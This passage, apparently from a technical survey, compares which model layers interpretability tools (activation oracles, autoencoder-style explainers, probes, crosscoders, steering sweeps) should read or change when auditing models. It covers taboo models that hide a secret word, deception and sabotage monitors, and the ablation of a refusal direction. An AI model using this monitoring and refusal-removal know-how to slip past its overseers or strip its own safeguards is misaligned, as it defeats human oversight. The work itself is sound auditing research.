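Torrielli and colleagues also found that an oracle's written answer can leave out information it has picked up. Nearly all wrong answers contained none of the 20 secret words. Instead, the oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or sometimes nothing. The researchers then used a method they call *forced choice*, in which they gave the oracle the 20 candidate words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

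| Target model | Layer | Free answer correct | Forced choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46 | 43% | 55% |

Forced choice is easier because the oracle can only choose from the list, but it also changes how the models rank. Gemma-2-9B's oracle did worst with free answers and second best with forced choice. The ranking of layers could change too, if an oracle is more likely to write "secret" at some depths than at others. Torrielli and colleagues ran their sweep with free answers only. Repeating it with forced choice would show whether the word becomes hard to read in the second half of Gemma-2-9B or the oracle only stops writing it.

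### Sweeps on other tasks

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles at 50% and 75% depth on three kinds of secret. The secret was a word or the user's gender in Gemma-2-9B models, and an encoded instruction from the prompt in a Llama-3.3-70B model. Oracles did worse at 75% on all three, although they had done about equally well at both depths on the yes-or-no questions.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the layer matters more for tasks unlike those in training, which is plausible. The yes-or-no questions resembled the training questions, so the oracles had learned to find that sort of answer at each trained depth. They had never been trained to find a secret, so they probably depended more on how strongly the layer represented the secret. But the tasks also differ in difficulty. A property such as the language of a text may be obvious at most depths, in which case performance would vary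 little across layers with any reading method.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and De Schamphelaere trained new oracles, each on 50 million tokens, to find the best layer for Qwen3-8B. Layer 22 of 36 (61%) did best, scoring 0.025 higher than layer 18 on their benchmark, AObench. That gain is smaller than the one from better training questions, which alone raised the original recipe's score from 0.244 to 0.310. They recommend about 65% depth as a default, but warn that the best layer may depend on the model and the application.

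AObench averages scores over 11 tasks, which include naming a secret word, predicting whether the model is about to backtrack, detecting sycophancy, and identifying the subject of a problem. Layer 22 could therefore have the highest average score without being the best layer for any single task.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also avoids the problem of unfamiliar layers, because it trains a separate adapter for each layer to turn an activation into a series of vectors that another language model processes as if they were words. Lack of training therefore can't explain why the early layers of Qwen3-4B did slightly worse than the middle-to-late ones.

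The layers may have differed more than their scores did. When the researchers removed the activations and kept only the fine-tuned language model, it still did fairly well on classification questions, because it had learned what typical answers look like. It did much worse at recalling facts and summarising the text. Any part of the score that doesn't depend on the activation is the same at every layer, which makes the curve flatter. A layer sweep should include a run without activations so that the researcher can subtract its score.

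### Layers the explainer was never trained on

The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also did well on the yes-or-no questions at 33% and 66% depth, which were not in their training data. This is less surprising than it sounds, because each block only adds to the residual stream. Suppose the k blocks after layer l add a vector at right angles to h_l. Then

cos(h_l, h_(l+k)) = ‖h_l‖ / ‖h_(l+k)‖

If the stream grows by 4.5% per block, as in GPT-2 XL, activations three blocks apart have a cosine similarity of 0.88, and those nine blocks apart 0.67. In Qwen3-8B, the layers at 33% and 66% depth are about three blocks from the nearest layer the oracle was trained on, so their activations look much like those in its training data.

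The first layer is an exception. *Building Better Activation Oracles* mentions that first-layer activations have a very low cosine similarity to those of other layers, and that the similarity between neighbouring layers is fairly stable after that. An explainer trained on the middle of the model should therefore do especially badly on the first layer.

An informal test of an NLA fits this. An independent researcher trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to all 28 layers without retraining, using 2,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, PubMed and Reddit. Reconstruction was best at layer 20, and the FVE was positive from layer 10 to layer 25. In the same range, the right activation was among the 10 best matches out of 500 for over 40% of the reconstructions. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the explanations were not significantly better than explanations of other texts.

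Rescaling the activations to the typical length at layer 20 made almost no difference. The researcher concluded that the activations' directions, not their lengths, cause the failures. But if the code scaled every activation to a fixed length before inserting it, as the original NLA code does, rescaling could not have made a difference anyway. Nor could it affect the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues.

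The failure at layer 27 may have a simpler cause, the model's final normalisation. Layer 27 is the last layer, counting from zero, and the Transformers library applies this normalisation before returning that layer's hidden state. The normalisation multiplies each dimension by a different learned weight, which changes the vector's direction. If the researcher took the activations from that output, the NLA received a different kind of vector at layer 27 than at the other layers.

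The researcher concludes that a few NLAs spaced across the network would be enough to cover it. This is probably right for the general topic of a text, since the retrieval result shows that the explanations stayed specific to the text up to 10 blocks away from the trained layer.

But an auditor usually reads another layer to find something that the usual layer doesn't show, and the test didn't measure this. Most of an explanation's claims about a text are equally true at layers 10 and 20, so an NLA could pass by describing only what the two layers have in common. A positive FVE is also a low bar, since even 0.05 would count.

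The test may also be too harsh on early layers. The reconstructor (AR) had learned to produce layer-20 activations, but the test compared its output with activations from other layers. Even if the verbalizer (AV) read layer 5 perfectly and described the text well, the AR would still turn that description into something like a layer-20 activation, which would match layer 5 poorly. Comparing the output with the same token's layer-20 activation would test the AV more fairly and require no new training.

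Bazzani and Mossing have better evidence that an NLA can find specific content at layers it wasn't trained on. They added vectors for 58 concepts to the residual stream of Qwen3-8B at layer 12, then gave activations from several layers to an NLA trained on layer 24. Its explanations mentioned the concept more reliably for layers 12 and 18 than for layer 24, so the lack of training on those layers was evidently not a serious obstacle. However, a vector added by a researcher may be much stronger than anything the model represents by itself, and later layers had not yet altered it at layer 12.

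To test the claim, a researcher could compare the layer-20 NLA with a second NLA trained on layer 10. Both would get the same layer-10 activations, with questions whose answers are easy to read at layer 10 but not at layer 20. If the layer-20 NLA did about as well, a few NLAs would be enough to cover the model's layers. Until someone runs this test, one NLA can serve as a quick check of nearby layers, but its failure to mention a concept at a layer it wasn't trained on is only weak evidence that the concept is absent there.

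### The secret word in Qwen3-8B

Published results on secret words seem to disagree about the best layer. Karvonen and colleagues found that 50% depth worked better than 75%. Torrielli and colleagues found the highest accuracy in Qwen3-8B between layers 22 and 30 (61% to 83% depth). For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA named the word more reliably from early layers than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on.

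| Study | Target model | Reader | Input | Words | Layers that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Oracle | Whole prompt or one token | 20 | 50% depth over 75% |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Oracle | Last 10 tokens | 20 | 24–50% depth |
| Torrielli and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Oracle | Last 10 tokens | 20 | 22–30 of 36 |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | NLA | One token | 6 | Early layers over layer 24 |

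Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. The comparison of 50% and 75% depth used Gemma-2-9B for the secret word, and its result agrees with Torrielli and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls in the second half of that model. Neither study found 50% better than 75% in Qwen3-8B.

That leaves two results for Qwen3-8B. Both teams used the taboo models that Karvonen and colleagues released, so the difference must come from the words, the reader, the scoring or the prompts.

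The choice of words probably explains much of this. Bazzani and Mossing report the early-layer advantage for "snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag". Torrielli and colleagues list how often the oracle named each of the 20 words at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, and these six are all among the seven it named most often. If the six had been chosen at random, the chance of all of them being in the top seven would be about 1 in 5,500. The oracle named these six 65% of the time on average, compared with 30% for the other 14.

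One explanation is that the taboo models for these six words represent their word strongly from an early layer onwards, while the other models only do so in later layers. An average over all 20 words would then peak late, even though some words are easy to read much earlier. Bazzani and Mossing seem to have selected these six words because they show the effect, so the six are not evidence about the average word.

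The reader could also matter. The oracle is asked for the secret word, but the NLA isn't. At layer 24, the NLA may therefore describe the reply the model is about to give and omit the word, even if the activation contains it. An early activation contains less about the reply, so the NLA may be more likely to mention the word.

The scoring also differs. Torrielli and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the first candidate word in it was the secret one. Bazzani and Mossing gave the NLA's explanation to another language model, which had three guesses at the secret word. If an explanation mentioned the night sky and the tides, the judge could guess "moon", but an oracle that answered "tides" would get no credit. Bazzani and Mossing's scoring would therefore favour early layers if they contain the word's associations more clearly than the word itself, although nobody has shown that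 they do.

The choice of prompts and tokens can change the result more than the choice of layer. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle reached 94% at layer 18, where Torrielli and colleagues got 41%. Bersia and Gaintseva used different taboo models and only five words, and they copied the activations from the model's replies instead of its prompts. When the reply is a hint, the oracle may only need to reconstruct the hint and guess the word from it. Bazzani and Mossing found that the NLA mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else.

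An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the oracle and the NLA the same activations, from the start of the assistant's turn, for all 20 words at every layer. With 15 prompts per word, this would take 10,800 readings per tool. The researcher would score both sets of answers with both methods and plot each word separately. If the oracle also did best at early layers on the six words, the words would explain the disagreement. If it still did best between layers 22 and 30, the reader or the scoring would be the more likely cause.

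Researchers should report average accuracy with a standard error that accounts for which words they tested. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy varies across words with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The standard error is therefore almost 5 points for an average over 20 words and more than 8 points for an average over six, however many prompts the researcher uses. Comparing layers on the same words reduces this error, because a word that is hard at one layer will often be hard at the next.

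### When nobody knows the answer

In a real audit, the auditor has no list of correct answers to use in choosing the layer. The auditor can still run the oracle at every depth it was trained on, sample several answers at each, and check how often the answers agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that a single answer about the secret word was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised accuracy to 94%, but left only 19% of the cases.

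Both this test and the similar ones by Torrielli and colleagues used agreement to judge answers, not to compare depths. Agreement on a generic word such as "secret" is uninformative at any depth. But if the oracle keeps giving the same specific answer at 75% depth and only vague ones at 25% and 50%, the auditor should investigate the specific answer first instead of taking a majority vote across depths. In Qwen3.6-27B, a majority vote would have favoured the two depths where the oracle could hardly read the secret word.

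## Reading several layers at once

An auditor who runs an oracle at three depths has to reconcile three answers. The alternative is to train one tool to combine activations from several layers, which could remove the need to choose a layer. The gains so far are mostly modest, and some of these tools end up relying on one or two of the layers they receive.

### Concatenating layers or averaging their scores

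The simplest way to combine layers in a probe is *concatenation*. The researcher joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. An *ensemble* instead trains a separate probe at each layer and averages the scores. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which looks for falsehoods and sabotage, fits linear probes independently at six depths from 30% to 90%. The score at layer l is

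s_l = w_l · h_l / κ_l + b_l

where κ_l is the typical length of that layer's activations. Dividing by κ_l puts all the layers on a similar scale, so the same training settings suit each of them.

An average of linear scores is itself a linear function of the concatenated vector, so the two methods differ only in how they find the weights. Training on the concatenated vector can find combinations that are not available in any single layer. In the XOR example, a linear probe needed a + b − 2d to tell whether a sentence was false. If the model overwrites a in the same block that writes d, no single layer contains all three numbers. A probe on the concatenated layers can still compute the sum and get all four cases right, but a linear probe on either layer alone gets at most three.

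An ensemble mainly helps by averaging out errors, which works only if the layers make different ones. If the errors of n layers have standard deviation σ and any two have correlation ρ, the error of the average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With six layers, this is only 4% below σ when ρ = 0.9, but 24% below when ρ = 0.5, so the layers in an ensemble should be far apart.

Concatenation has a greater risk of overfitting. In Llama-3.1-8B, it increases the number of weights from 4,096 to 131,072 if the probe reads all 32 layers. Compute is not a problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the cost of an all-layer linear probe on Gemma 3 27B at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 54 billion for the model itself. (The estimate assumes 46 layers and the model has 62, but this makes no practical difference.)

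Results on accuracy are mixed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has the clearest evidence for using many layers. Its probes, which detect harmful conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, got worse as they read fewer layers. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all layers did about as well on a safety-classification task as a linear probe on a single layer at 80% depth. When the probes had a small hidden layer, the all-layer probe did worse than the single-layer one.

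Averaging the activations themselves is a third option, but it discards the differences between layers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares averaging with keeping the layers separate for predicting which steps of a model's reasoning are important. Keeping them separate raised a linear probe's accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points when the model had read the steps in context, but made almost no difference without context. Small transformers that read every token at every layer did worse than the simpler probes and took much more compute to train.

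### Truth as a Trajectory

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, classify the path that an activation takes through the layers. Their method, TaT, starts with the *displacement* at each token t and layer l, which is whatever the next block adds to the residual stream:

d_(t,l) = h_(t,l+1) − h_(t,l)

TaT puts all the displacements into one sequence, with every layer of the first token followed by every layer of the second, and so on. An LSTM, a small recurrent network that processes a sequence one item at a time, then predicts whether the answer in the text is correct. Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler descriptions of the path, such as the length of each step or how sharply the path turns, but none worked consistently across datasets.

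When trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on the others, TaT beat a linear probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It did so for all eight training datasets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points on average. On new questions from the training dataset, it lost to the probe in three of the eight cases. Its advantage is therefore mostly in transfer to other datasets.

The middle layer might have been a poor choice for the probe, so Damirchi and colleagues also trained probes on each of the last 16 layers. The table shows average accuracy over the nine test datasets. (The paper does not describe its layer sweep as an average, but the middle-layer figures match the averages in its main results.)

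| Training dataset | Probe, last layer | Probe, middle layer (17 of 32) | Probe, best layer | TaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 66.5% | 71.0% | 71.9% (layer 18) | 79.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 69.7% | 72.4% | 73.8% (layer 20) | 77.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% (layer 18) | 78.4% |

Layer 18 was best for two of the three datasets and within 2 points of the best for the third, so a single layer would have served fairly well, although Damirchi and colleagues emphasise that no layer was best for all three. The ARC-Easy probe dropped from 73.8% at layer 20 to 68.2% at layer 21. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a drop this large probably comes partly from noise in training. Even the best layer closes only about a tenth to a quarter of the gap to TaT, so a bad choice among the layers tested does not explain TaT's advantage. The sweep did not cover the first half of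 the model.

TaT also has other advantages over the probe, which is linear and reads only the last token. Damirchi and colleagues separated some of these by restricting what the LSTM could read. These figures are average accuracies on datasets other than the training one:

| Classifier | Tokens | Layers | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Last | Middle | 70.5% | 71.0% |
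| LSTM | All | Middle | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM | Last | All | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| LSTM | All | All | 79.3% | 76.3% |

Adding layers at one token improved results by 3 to 5 points, but adding tokens at one layer did not improve them. This is good evidence that the other layers helped.

There is less support for the idea that displacements work better than raw activations. Compared with an LSTM that read displacements, one that read raw activations transferred better when trained on ARC-Challenge (83.6%), about equally well when trained on ARC-Easy, and worse when trained on OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). Averaged over the three, the difference is less than a point. The displacements add up to the activations, apart from the embedding, so the two inputs contain nearly the same information.

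TaT's result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also looks suspicious. TaT scored 96.9% after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Perhaps the classifier learned something about how the answers were formatted. If BoolQ is excluded, the gain from training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 to 4.2 points.

Running the LSTM separately added 10.5 milliseconds to a 64-millisecond forward pass. That delay is acceptable, but a monitor has to save every token's activation at every layer, and the LSTM's output does not show which layers mattered.

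### One sparse autoencoder for all layers

SAEs trained separately on each layer number their features independently, so feature 500 at layer 12 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 13. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on activations from every layer of a Pythia model. This SAE reads one activation at a time and uses the same dictionary at every layer. The training loss averages the fraction of variance left unexplained at each layer, which keeps the longest vectors from dominating the loss. The SAE reconstructed activations about as well as single-layer SAEs.

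Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer varied between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones, because the residual stream preserves information.

They measured this by treating the layer at which a feature is active as a random variable, weighted by the feature's strength. If a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another, the variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. In the SAEs, the variance within a single token was about 1% of a feature's variance over all tokens. But the features were not tied to particular layers, since the average feature's variance over all tokens was 54% to 86% of the variance for all features combined, with higher values in larger models.

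A concept's direction may change from block to block, and a shared dictionary would then need several features for it. Lawson and colleagues tested this by using the tuned lens, a learned version of the logit lens, to translate every layer into the last layer's coordinates. The results barely changed. However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may not line up the directions of concepts unrelated to that prediction.

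A feature that appears at layer 12 in one conversation may appear at layer 15 in the next, and a monitor that reads only layer 12 would miss it. With a multi-layer SAE, the monitor should check the feature at every layer and record its highest strength.

### Crosscoders

A *crosscoder* allows a feature to have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one list of feature strengths f from all the layers together, then use it to rebuild each layer:

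f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

ĥ_l = D_l f + c_l

The training loss is

Σ_l ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖D_(l,i)‖

where D_(l,i) is feature i's direction at layer l and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature that contributes to many layers pays a larger penalty, but it can replace several features in separate SAEs.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs with the same total number of features, but it was about half as efficient for the same training compute because every feature has weights at all 18 layers. Limiting each feature to a few neighbouring layers reduced the compute and the benefit about equally.

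Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. Their directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the feature was strong. This supports the idea that requiring a feature to have the same direction at every layer is too strict for a multi-layer SAE.

Having large weights at many layers doesn't mean that a feature depends on all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this by replacing one layer's activation with zeros and measuring the relative change S_l in a feature's strength. They then calculated

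coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

With eight layers, this measure ranges from 1, if the feature depends on a single layer, to 8, if it depends on all of them equally. It was more than 7 when calculated from the sizes of the weights, but averaged about 2 when calculated from the features' actual dependence on each layer. The features of an ordinary crosscoder therefore mostly rely on one or two layers.

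These crosscoders also did worse than per-layer SAEs in three of four models when Demou and colleagues used individual features to classify texts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 51 for the crosscoder and 65 for the SAEs.

Their solution, the fmxcoder, builds all the layers' weights from a smaller set of shared components. During training, it can also hide each layer with 5% probability to keep features from depending on any one layer. F1 scores rose to 74–82 without this masking. Adding it about doubled coherence but lowered F1 to 68–74, which still beat the per-layer SAEs. The masked version's features used more layers but classified less well, which suggests that the shared components caused most of the gain, rather than the wider use of layers. All of these results come from eight middle-layer sites and one training run per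 version.

### A verbalizer with 28 layers of input

The baseline NLA that Bazzani and Mossing trained on Qwen3-8B sometimes did better with activations from early layers than with those from layer 24, its own layer. So they trained a version whose verbalizer (AV) receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 in 28 separate slots. The reconstructor (AR) still rebuilds only layer 24.

The multilayer NLA named the secret word more reliably than the baseline in the six taboo models whose words were easiest to read in early layers. It also detected artificially added concepts at lower strengths. Bazzani and Mossing note that the second improvement is unsurprising, because they added the concepts at layer 12, which the new AV could read directly. The six taboo models were a favourable test for the same reason. On the other evaluations, the multilayer NLA did about as well as the baseline or better.

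Neither this nor any of their other changes to the NLA's input affected the results of two evaluations. One was about whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, and the other was about the age of a blog's author. The activations may contain little information about either, in which case no choice of layers would help.

The training reward also gives the AV little reason to use the other 27 layers, because one of its slots already contains the layer-24 activation that the AR has to rebuild. The other layers cannot add information about that target, although they may contain the same information in a form that is easier to put into words. The AV may also learn to use them during the warm start, when it is trained to summarise the text from the whole stack. Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge that the AV may leave out useful information from another layer if it doesn't help to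 rebuild layer 24.

Rebuilding four earlier layers as well did not clearly help. The five layers may have so much in common that one description is good enough for all of them. A different reward, such as one for rebuilding only what layer 12 contains and layer 24 does not, might bring out more early information, but nobody has published a test of this.

The larger input adds little to the compute needed to write an explanation, since the AV writes up to 150 tokens anyway. Storage increases much more. At two bytes per number, 28 activations take about 230 kilobytes per token, so a 10,000-token transcript needs 2.3 gigabytes instead of the 80 megabytes needed for one activation per token.

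The explanation also no longer shows which layer the information came from. If it mentions "moon", the word could have come from layer 9 or layer 30. An auditor could replace one slot at a time with the activation from an unrelated text and see when "moon" disappears, much as Demou and colleagues did with crosscoders. But this requires 28 additional explanations per token, or more if the auditor samples several for each slot, so reading a few layers separately might take less compute.

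### An oracle with five layers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a gain of 0.05 on AObench from giving the oracle activations from layers 21 to 25 of Qwen3-8B. If the baseline is layer 18, moving to layer 22 accounts for half of this gain, and adding the other four layers accounts for the rest. The largest improvement was on questions about how two models differ. Training can take longer because the prompts are longer. The paper concludes that one well-chosen layer gives most of the gain.

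The gain may come from repetition rather than new information. Adjacent layers are very similar, so five of them partly repeat the same vector. In the same paper, making the oracle's input vectors stronger also raised the score slightly, and repetition might have a similar effect. Giving the oracle five copies of layer 22 would test this. Widely spaced layers would be more likely to add new information, but the paper only reports results for five neighbouring ones.

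### Describing the change between two layers

An auditor may want to know what a group of blocks did, which a combined reading does not show. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a *natural language transcoder* for this. It works like an NLA, but its input and target are the difference between two activations at the same token:

Δ = h_M − h_N, with M > N

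In the first test, Δ covered all 24 blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from the embedding to the last block's output. During the warm start, the verbalizer learned from summaries of which tokens had become more or less likely between the two points. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE from 0.12 to 0.50. Hao checked whether each of 100 explanations plausibly predicted what came next and whether its claims about which tokens the blocks had promoted or suppressed were correct. Only 20 passed both checks, and 24 failed both. The explanations often had the right broad category, such as a date, but the wrong details.

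This test is weak evidence about whether the method can describe computation, because the change over the whole model is almost the same as the final activation. If the residual stream becomes eight times as long, as in GPT-2 XL, and the blocks' total contribution is at right angles to the embedding, the cosine between Δ and the final activation is 0.99. This may be why the explanations sometimes described a token as promoted by the blocks when it was merely likely at the end. A test over four or five middle blocks would be more informative, though Δ would still show only what the blocks added, not how they computed it.

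### When a second layer is worth its cost

To test whether a linear probe benefits from a second layer, a researcher can train one probe on the best single layer and another on that layer plus a distant one, then compare them on a kind of data that neither has seen. The second layer should stay only if the gain is larger than its standard error, preferably about twice as large. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains probes on small models to grade text, selects layers in a similar way. It ranks them, tests combinations of the best ones, and prefers the more stable combination and the one with fewer layers if there is a tie.

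For tools that write text, reading another layer leaves less of the budget for other uses, especially reading more tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the original oracle, when explaining why a model was about to backtrack, scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token alone and 2.10 from the last 50. No published gain from giving an oracle more layers to read is that large, although the scores are on different scales. For an auditor who has read only one token, adding tokens is therefore a better first step than adding layers.

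A second layer is worth reading if the auditor has a specific reason to expect it to show something the first doesn't. In the Haiku 3.5 model organism, for example, NLAs at two-thirds depth described the model's separate habits, and the one just before the midpoint named their common cause. In a case like this, two separate explainers are safer than a combined one because the auditor can see which layer each claim came from and neither explainer has to reconstruct the other's layer. If a probe sweep or the J-lens shows no difference between the two depths, one layer is enough.

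## Testing whether the model uses what was read at that layer

Testing whether the model uses a property that a tool has read from an activation requires changing the activation. The layer where this change has the most effect can be many layers away from the one where the property is easiest to read.

There are three common ways to change an activation. *Patching* replaces it with the activation from another run, for example from the same prompt with a different city in it. *Ablation* removes something from it, often a single direction. If r̂ is a direction of length 1, then

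h' = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

has no component along r̂ and is otherwise the same as h. *Steering* adds a vector v with strength α:

h' = h + αv

Patching doesn't require the researcher to know a direction, and the new activation is one that the model actually produces. But the researcher has to limit the patch to one or a few tokens. Patching every token at a layer would give the remaining layers exactly the same input as in the other run, so the output would match that run's output whichever layer was patched.

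### Othello: best read late, best changed in the middle

A clear example of the difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses comes from small transformers that play the board game Othello. These models receive only lists of moves, never a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a way to test whether such a model uses the board state that a probe can read. The researcher changes the activations until the probe's output is a board with one square altered, then checks whether the model's predicted moves fit the altered board.

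Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, ran this kind of test one layer at a time on an eight-layer model. Their linear probes classified each square as empty, "mine" or "yours". Accuracy rose from 90.8% at layer 1 to 98.3% at layer 4 and 99.5% at layers 6 to 8.

Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves that led to different boards, changed the activation for one board to match the other, and compared the model's scores for the next move, averaging over 50 games. The intervention worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no apparent effect at the last two layers, where the probes were most accurate. They suggest that the model finishes computing the board state by about layer 5 and uses that middle-layer information to choose its move.

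They also found that a one-layer model contained a readable board but did not respond to the intervention, and concluded that it doesn't use the board to choose its moves. This is weak evidence if they changed the activation after the model's only block, because no later block could have used the new board.

### Too late and too early

A toy model shows how interventions can fail both before and after the right layer. Suppose block 1 computes from the earlier tokens whether a square is occupied and writes the answer, b. Block 2 computes the answer again and corrects b if it is wrong. Block 4 uses b to choose a move, and the output depends only on that move. A probe can read b after any of the six blocks.

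| Researcher flips b after block | Does the output change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Block 2 corrects b |
| 2 or 3 | Yes | Block 4 reads the wrong b |
| 4, 5 or 6 | No | The model has already chosen the move |

After the last block of a real model, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. If we ignore the normalisation, adding a direction v there changes the token scores by W_U v, so v has an effect only if it lines up with the directions for particular output tokens. There is little reason to expect that of a direction for an occupied square.

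An intervention at an early layer can fail even if no block is dedicated to correcting errors, because attention can copy the original information again from the other tokens, which are unchanged. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that an Othello model changed its predictions only when the researchers intervened at enough layers. The paper suggests that the residual stream may still have contained information from earlier layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) distinguishes reading a model's representation of the world, which may take only one layer, from controlling it, which may require changes at several.

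*MetaOthello* (2026) added probe directions at every layer and notes that this steers the model most strongly but may steer it too much. The residual stream carries each added vector forward, so the additions accumulate. Intervening at every layer also can't show which layer matters.

### How to run a causal sweep

A causal sweep repeats the same intervention at one layer at a time:

1. Choose a behaviour that can be scored, such as whether the model refuses, and a set of prompts.
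2. At each layer, compute a direction for the property from training examples. The difference between the two class means is a simple choice.
3. Add it at that layer only, to the same tokens each time, with a length proportional to the layer's typical activation length: h' = h + α m_l v/‖v‖, where m_l is the median length at layer l. Try several values of α.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length.
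5. Score both the behaviour and the coherence of the text. Choose α on half of the prompts and report the results on the other half.
6. Plot the effect, minus the effect of the random directions, on the same axis as the probe's accuracy.

Without this scaling, the same vector would be a smaller change at later layers, where activations are longer. The median is safer than the mean because a few tokens have extremely long vectors.

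Sensible values of α depend on how many tokens and layers the researcher changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from believing it was being tested by adding vectors at every layer. A strength of 0.1, relative to the average length at the middle layer, generally kept the text coherent. When they changed a single token at one layer in their rhyme experiment, they needed 0.5.

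Interventions of equal relative length can still change the property by different amounts. Suppose the distance between the class means is 2% of the activation's length at layer 5 and 20% at layer 20. With α = 0.2, the intervention moves the activation by ten times that distance at layer 5 but by just that distance at layer 20. The researcher can scale by the distance between the means instead, and ideally should report results for both scalings.

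A random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.016, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. A direction for an unrelated property, computed in the same way, is a stricter control.

### How the refusal study chose its layer

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) chose a layer by the effect of an intervention rather than by probe accuracy. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each combination of layer and formatting token after the user's request, they computed one candidate direction by subtracting the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones.

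They then tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. To save time, they didn't generate full answers. They measured the log-odds that the model's first token was one that typically begins a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose ablation reduced refusals of harmful instructions the most, subject to three conditions:

- Adding it at its own layer had to push the average log-odds of refusing harmless instructions above zero.
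- Ablating it had to leave the next-token predictions on harmless instructions nearly unchanged (a KL divergence below 0.1).
- It had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

The last condition excludes directions that merely stop the model from writing words like "I". Such a direction would prevent refusals without revealing anything about how the model decides to refuse.

The chosen layers ranged from 26% depth in Llama-2 70B to 78% in Qwen 72B, with a median of 56%. The chosen layer was at 50% depth or later in all the Qwen, Yi and Gemma models, but earlier in four of the five Llama models. For Llama-3 70B, the chosen direction barely passed the first condition, with average log-odds of 0.126, so it was much better at removing refusals than at causing them.

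The directions came from these layers, but refusal doesn't necessarily happen there. For ablation, Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token, so that no later block could write it back. They added it at only one layer, which makes the addition test more informative about depth.

When intervening on one direction works, other directions may work too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *MetaOthello* found that probe directions learned under one set of Othello rules were nearly as good at changing the board under another set, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence that the layer matters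 than that the researcher has found the exact direction the model uses.

### Separate layers for detection and steering

In Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers to probe separately from the layers to steer. They steered five neighbouring layers at once because the effect was spread over several layers.

| Behaviour | Layer chosen for detection | Layers chosen for steering |
|---|---|---|
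| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |

To choose the steering layers, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They measured the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If this difference is PD⁻ without steering, PD* with steering, and PD⁺ for transcripts that do show the behaviour, the *normalised indirect effect* is

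NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

An NIE of 0 means that steering didn't change the answer, and 1 means that it moved the answer fully to the level of the other class. They measured the NIE at each layer and chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total NIE.

This method probably favours early layers. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens, but the model gave its answer at a later token, which had to get the information through attention. If attention copies most of that information by layer 15, steering the transcript at layer 20 is too late, even if the model would still use the property at layer 20 while writing its own reply.

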